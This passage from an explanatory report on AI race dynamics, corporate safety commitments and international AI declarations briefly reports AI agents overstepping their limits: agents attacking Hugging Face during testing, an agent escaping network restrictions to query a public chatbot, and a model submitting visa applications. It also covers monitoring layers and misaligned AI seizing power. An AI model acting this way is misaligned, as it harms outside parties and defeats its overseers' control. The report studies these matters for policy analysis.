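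In one example, two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.4 and the weaker 0.3. The stronger team wins again, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, the size of its lead, without letting the weaker team overtake it. The weaker team could catch up only by abandoning every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent.

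Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the first row of the next table. The other rows each change one thing.

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, so skill matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. If µ, the measure of how much skill matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners on safety under those conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

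Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and it can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that two equally capable developers value the outcomes as in the model, that a careful developer never causes a disaster, and that a racing one always beats a careful one but causes a disaster with probability *r*. If both are careful, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 1 − *e*/2. Racing against a careful rival has an expected value of 1 − *r*, so a developer would race if *r* were below *e*/2, which is 50 per cent at maximum enmity and 10 per cent at an enmity of 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Promises to share the gains could have a similar effect, since they make losing less bad.

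In the model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be open with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some information about their capabilities when they published their loss curves in late 2026. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements, and they learn only about capability. Developers in a stag hunt need evidence that their rivals are keeping their safety promises. An inspector could report on whether a company follows its safety rules without revealing how good its next model is.

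### What the model leaves out

The teams choose their safety levels only once. Real companies release models every few weeks, so a careful company can respond to a rival's carelessness at the next release, and the prospect of that response may keep the rival careful. That prospect no longer deters a company that expects its next model to win the race permanently.

Each team also knows exactly how much danger its shortcuts create, whereas real developers can be wrong about this. OpenAI improved the security of its test environments in August 2026, but an agent got out of one in September. A developer that overestimates its own safety will take too much risk even without a rival.

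In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a company in second place can also do harm, and so can an unreleased AI system. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were still in testing.

Some safety work pays for itself, because customers prefer software that does what they ask. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, which exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed for this kind of work. The model fits better for precautions against a rare catastrophe, since customers can't see those precautions when they choose a product.

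The model also leaves out governments, contracts and penalties. The windfall clause model described earlier includes a contract, and its results suggest that companies in a dangerous race may want to be bound if the others are too.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, but much of the argument applies to both. They reconstruct the case for racing, usually made on behalf of the United States, from four premises:

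1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to build AGI or probably will.

On this view, the country should speed up its own AI development, avoid rules that would slow it down, and try to slow its competitors.

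A better argument for racing, from people who take the risks of AI seriously, is that a careful leader can use a head start to make its AI safe. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend a year on safety and still finish first, which a developer one month ahead can't do. The model supports this argument when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety level then rises in proportion to its lead.

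Another part of the argument is that a careful developer who drops out of the race leaves the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause, concerned that pausing while rivals continued could leave the world less safe.

Working at the frontier may also help safety research directly. Researchers can best study dangerous behaviour in models capable of it, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. If alignment research advances only as fast as the models do, slowing model development gains little. Supporters of racing add that reaching AGI earlier would bring cures and economic growth sooner.

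A head start makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and the leader will be under pressure to stay ahead instead. It may have raised money by promising to keep its lead, or its government may value the lead for its own sake. A country determined to keep its whole lead can't slow down for safety, because slowing down would let rivals catch up. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead and was "going to keep it that way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

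### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four premises and argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for the likely winner. They describe five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- Whoever controls an obedient AI uses it to dominate the world.
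- A country that is about to lose the race starts a war to stop the winner.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems because competitors who do so get ahead.

Technical alignment research addresses only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to create and can't speed up as fast as machines. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

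AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each could strike back after an attack. AI might help one side find the other's missiles and submarines, or let swarms of autonomous weapons disable them. A government that believed an enemy could do this, even wrongly, might prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning. Faster military decisions would also leave less time to notice a mistake or call the other side.

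Racing can undermine safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI's abilities stay below the level they know how to handle. A test that shows the AI is about to pass that level is useful only if the developer can stop. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of progress, it halves that time.

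The second premise is also open to doubt. A small lead may not bring a decisive advantage. If capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep because pushing the frontier forward may cost more than catching up, and because AI companies can't yet protect their models from thieves working for a major government. A rival that expected to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

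The risk of theft also weakens the case for a careful developer having a head start. If a rival steals the leader's best model, the leader no longer has two years to spend on safety. Better security would help, but it would protect a reckless leader just as well as a careful one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the fourth premise that no country can be certain its opponent will race, and that each country's behaviour affects the other's. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, which they think would deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

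Their payoff table doesn't fully support their argument. They first value a race between both countries at 2 for each, as a supporter of racing might, and then lower this to 1 because of the risks. But a country that is careful alone gets 0, so racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does.

Two further changes to the payoffs would alter that result, and their reasoning supports both. A country that races alone can also cause a catastrophe, and it may not gain a decisive advantage even if it succeeds. If these risks lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, the game would become a stag hunt. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If that pushed the value of a mutual race below 0, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival raced.

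Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous racing is and how bad losing would be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 1 per cent and expects a rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny will want to race, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent and thinks a rival's victory would be bad but survivable will not. But even the first person should prefer an enforceable agreement, because it would lower the chance of catastrophe without letting the rival win.

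### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has unilaterally paused training more than once, which the simplest prisoner's dilemma does not predict. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a new monitoring system added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. With the same number of chips, OpenAI could then do about 17 per cent less of that work. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by early September it had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

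OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI said it had stopped training its most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others.

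The pause covered only internal development, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company's monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more alignment work.

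According to Constantin, OpenAI said in November that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and argued that cautious companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. OpenAI has an interest in stressing this disadvantage because it wants its competitors to accept limits. But it is hard to doubt that pausing puts a company at some disadvantage, since a company that isn't training its best models loses time to any rival that is.

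Both pauses came after OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their test environments. Carrying on could have led to lawsuits, angry governments and more attacks on outsiders, so stopping was partly in the company's commercial interest. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop alone when the danger is visible and the fix may take only weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year over a danger that researchers suspect but can't demonstrate. At a briefing on the August security measures, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune (2026).

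### New models after the calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September, within days of their leaders' calls for a slower pace. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the announcements came within hours of each other, as the companies competed on price. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) remarked that the frontier was supposed to be slowing down. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI did not consider itself locked in a race that would force it into rash decisions.

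The releases continued the following week. On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had extremely high standards for the models it delivers to users. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. On 29 September, OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched its existing GPT-6 Astra at a lower price.

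These releases don't prove that the calls were insincere. Amodei had asked for slower progress at the frontier, and most of the new models were cheaper versions of what the companies already sold. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman had said pacing did not mean an end to innovation. Some of the releases also came with new protections. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026).

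But cheaper models still contribute to the race, because they bring in customers whose money can pay for the next round of training. A company that holds back a product risks losing those customers to a rival. A promise to slow only the most advanced training does not remove this pressure. OpenAI withheld its strongest new model on safety grounds and was selling a cheaper one a day later.

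## Promises made by companies

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise like this restrains a company only if it is specific enough to break, outsiders can tell when it has been broken, and breaking it would harm the company. Companies have made many promises about advanced AI since then, but few meet all three conditions.

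### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a short statement of principles about AGI, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

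Keeping the promise would remove one competitor, which usually makes the race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But suppose a rival announces that it has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply, perhaps sincerely, that the true figure is 40 per cent, that the rival isn't careful enough, or that OpenAI itself is closer. The Charter names nobody else to decide. It also doesn't specify whether "assisting" means handing over computer chips or only giving advice. If OpenAI kept competing, it would risk only some embarrassment.

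OpenAI has since moved away from the promise without clearly withdrawing it. In April 2026 it published new principles that omit the promise (Euronews, 2026), although the 2018 text was still on its website in June. Altman had written in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. That is a reasonable argument against uniting behind one project, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing. The new principles promise "universal prosperity" and, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, put more weight on economic questions than the Charter did.

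OpenAI's official mission has changed even more often. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" had disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions by year and found that the 2024 version dropped almost everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The remaining words are close to Bostrom's common good principle, but no one could use them to show that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

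### The profit cap and the nonprofit's control

When OpenAI began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limits was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. The cap was also a way to share the benefits, though like a windfall clause, it would matter only if the company became extraordinarily profitable.

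OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. If the cap would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total, for example, the nonprofit would have received all returns above that amount, whereas the Foundation would now receive about 26 per cent of them if it keeps its stake.

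| Total the business pays out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share without it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement than under the cap if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's most valuable companies. It does much worse if OpenAI builds a superintelligence and earns a large part of the world's income, which is the case the cap was meant for. The nonprofit has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would reduce this shortfall.

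OpenAI found it harder to change its legal structure than its mission statement, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue to protect a charity's assets and it had to negotiate with both. It first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025. Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

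Of OpenAI's promises, these would have the most serious consequences if broken, because a state official could take the company to court over them. Breaches could be hard to detect, however. Outsiders would notice if the committee stopped a release, but they might never learn that it had seen a good reason to stop one and let it go ahead anyway.

A board's formal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. A future board that wanted to halt a profitable model would have to expect similar resistance.

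### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the trustees own no shares, so people with no financial stake in the company have a say in how it balances safety against profit. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which makes the trust least secure when its decisions would cost shareholders a lot of money.

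Anthropic's main safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections fell behind. This was much more specific than OpenAI's Charter. But Anthropic could rewrite a promise that became a burden instead of breaking it, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not.

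Other changes have made Anthropic's conduct easier to examine. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and outsiders review some of these reports. In April 2026 it revised the policy again to give its independent governance body a larger role in those reviews, according to the website Signal and Syntax. The 14-day wait it adopted in November is a new but short restriction on its own pace.

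The reviews can be critical. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though this doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the review also drew on unpublished material, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, so people who read the published verdict could not see all of the evidence behind it.

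Over these revisions, Anthropic has promised less restraint in what it builds and more disclosure. This is a loss if the main danger is that a company knowingly builds something too dangerous, but it may be a gain if the company is more likely to deceive itself about its own models, because an outside reviewer might catch the error.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The widest set of company promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed them, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

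Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft in time for the summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. None of these companies faced a penalty, because the commitments don't provide for one.

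The promise not to build is weaker because each company sets its own thresholds, and some frameworks let the company relax its requirements in certain circumstances. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Even so, one careless company could lead others to loosen their standards without any company breaking a promise.

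Companies also dispute what counts as a breach. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and it had described the early release as experimental. That label did little to reduce the risk, because millions of people could use the model before the report came out. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for such reports, and nobody is responsible for settling the dispute.

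### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest promises in the United States are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI). The title is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

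Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the Accord at a state dinner and drafted it. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) also reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Both had signed the Seoul commitments.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

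1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Large companies already oversee their accounts this way, and the design is sensible. If a model escapes its test environment, several groups of people should learn of it, and the last of them can overrule the chief executive. But all four layers deal with safety, and the signatories made no promise about sharing the gains or about whose ideals the models should serve.

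The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table shows how easily an outsider could tell if a company had broken its promise.

| Deadline | Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since a company could rename an existing team |
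| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | No, because a company that misses the date may still have aimed to meet it |

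The dates are an improvement, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and keep its promise even if the firm took three years to report. The wording on the board committee is even softer, as the companies "will aim to have" it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

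Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". They noted that some of the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to. Like OpenAI's proposed capability limits, the Accord has no stated penalty.

A company that breached the Accord might still face consequences because of who leads the task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its other leader. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it, the commission might have a case, though it would have to choose to bring one.

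The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the government for contracts and permits may take this warning seriously even without a law behind it. But its force depends on the attitude of one administration, and companies can't be sure what would lead the government to act on it.

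### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see mainly what a company chose to show them. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR corrected people who took it for an auditor, saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Anthropic changed this arrangement in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

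METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customers' data or details of how a model is built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

An assessment METR published three weeks later shows how much redaction can matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is perhaps the most important thing for outsiders to know about a company that may be approaching recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic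 explained that the information could help other developers go faster.

That is a serious reason, since publishing a better training method would speed up the race that the assessment was meant to help control. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. But readers of the newer assessment must largely take METR's word for its conclusions.

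Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's statement was accurate but would have misled most readers, and METR could point this out only because it had access to the private report.

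OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter more than a redaction if a dangerous model were about to be released.

The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

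METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, which one would not expect from a captured evaluator. The objection about METR's lack of authority is harder to answer. A bank can't send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings, and their agency can order the bank to change course. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. But people would certainly notice if it did so just after a critical report, so Anthropic does have something to lose.

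### How companies have scored

In their 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure whether companies keep such promises. They examined eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They turned each promise into a list of criteria and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half.

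The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Companies got credit only for precautions they had made public, and they have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. The 11 may therefore have protected their models, but the public had no way of knowing whether they had kept the promise.

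The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. On existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, no company scored above a D. Google DeepMind responded that its safety work would keep pace with its models' abilities.

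The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a company might suspect it of choosing harsh criteria. The grades also predate the escapes and the outside assessors of 2026. Still, both studies found that companies differ widely, which is a reason to doubt that a common pledge will make them behave alike.

### Do promises prepare the way for law or delay it?

Defenders of voluntary promises see them as a first draft of the law, because companies can sign a pledge in weeks and find out which measures work, while a legislature may need years to pass a bill. The Biden administration took this view of the commitments it obtained in 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the White House announced plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation at the same time. When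 more companies signed that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action".

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described it as building on the companies' commitments. But Congress did not turn the promises into a general law on AI safety, and President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, on returning to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

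Critics think promises take pressure off legislators. O'Brien and Miller noted in 2023 that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Accord called for outside auditors again three years later. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves on the day he signed it, and said he would not support "guardrails" on AI. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

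The best evidence for defenders of voluntary promises is SB 53, a law California passed in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies had promised something close to this at Seoul. Legislators could require it partly because the leading companies were already doing it and could hardly call it impossible.

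The Accord could lead to something similar, since its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps". That depends largely on whether the government treats the Accord as a trial for legislation or a substitute for it. The signs are mixed, because the same administration issued an order in December 2025 against what it considers a costly patchwork of state AI laws. If the federal government blocked state laws and passed none of its own, the public would have to rely mostly on the companies' promises.

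A law that only makes companies keep their own promises rewards a company for promising little, because a vague framework is hard to violate. Legislators would therefore also need to set minimum content for the promises, including thresholds that a company can't rewrite alone and a date by which auditors must report. Even then, an American law would not reach a developer in China. Some of the same companies have signed the Paris Call, a declaration that governments have also signed, but China's government has not.

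## Declarations and compacts between governments

Governments have tried to reach developers outside their own borders by signing joint statements on AI. They have held an AI summit every year since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 they produced several more texts. Hardly any of these documents create a legal duty, but they show what rival states are willing to say together, and anyone drafting a treaty later would probably start from their wording.

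The table compares declarations from three of the summits (Bletchley Park in England, Paris, and New Delhi) with three texts from the autumn of 2026.

| Text | Benefit for all | Shared values | Safety | Did the United States and China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI should be safe "for the good of all" | Human rights, fairness, privacy, accountability | Names a risk of catastrophic harm and says developers should test | Both |
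| Paris statement, February 2025 | Narrower digital divides, less market concentration | Human rights, inclusion, sustainability | One aim among many | Only China |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI resources | "Welfare for all, happiness of all", national sovereignty | Voluntary measures | Both |
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | No wider gap in access to AI | International law, human control | Mandatory tests before release, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Neither |
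| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | AI "widely available to all" | A common duty to protect citizens | Outside tests "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Neither |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | AI for science and medicine | Human control | Independent checks, openness about risks | Not yet negotiated |

### Benefit and values

The benefit these texts describe is mostly access to AI. The Paris statement, as published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, mentions bridging digital divides and favours open models. Access is useful, but it isn't the share of the gains that Bostrom and colleagues would give to everyone who bears the risk. A university in Nairobi might get cheap use of a model while all the model's profits go to shareholders in California. None of the texts names a sum, a percentage or a minimum standard of living, so it would be hard to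 show that a signatory had failed to share enough.

The clauses on values rely heavily on human rights. At Bletchley, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to base their AI principles on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which both mention human rights, but has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The agreement is therefore only on wording, as it was among the ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied.

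Human control became the most prominent shared value in 2026. The leaders' call of September, reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Hardly anyone disputes this requirement, but a dictator who ruled the world through an obedient superintelligence would meet it. Principle 23 of the Asilomar list at least rules out such a dictatorship.

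### Safety clauses and the states that refused them

The strongest description of the danger came from Bletchley, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Some critics thought this exaggerated. *World first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley* names Lewis Liu, the head of a machine learning start-up, as one of the most outspoken.

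Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out common thresholds for severe risk, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* calls "red lines". China took part but did not sign. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. A more lasting result of Seoul was an agreement by ten countries and the EU to coordinate the technical work of their publicly backed safety institutes.

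About 60 countries signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the text did too little, because it lacked practical detail on global governance and hardly addressed national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

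More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because its measures were voluntary. Other states can therefore infer very little from an endorsement about what the signatory will do.

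### Resolutions and new bodies at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The first, proposed by the United States, asks states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it covers only non-military AI. The second, proposed by China, asks richer countries to help poorer ones build the skills and infrastructure to use AI.

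In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss rules. It was first held in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The United States objected even to these bodies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

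The panel can still be useful because rival governments are more likely to accept findings from scientists they jointly appointed than from each other's intelligence services. It has also been willing to speak plainly, warning on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

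The Security Council has more power than the Assembly because it can bind every member state. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such an order.

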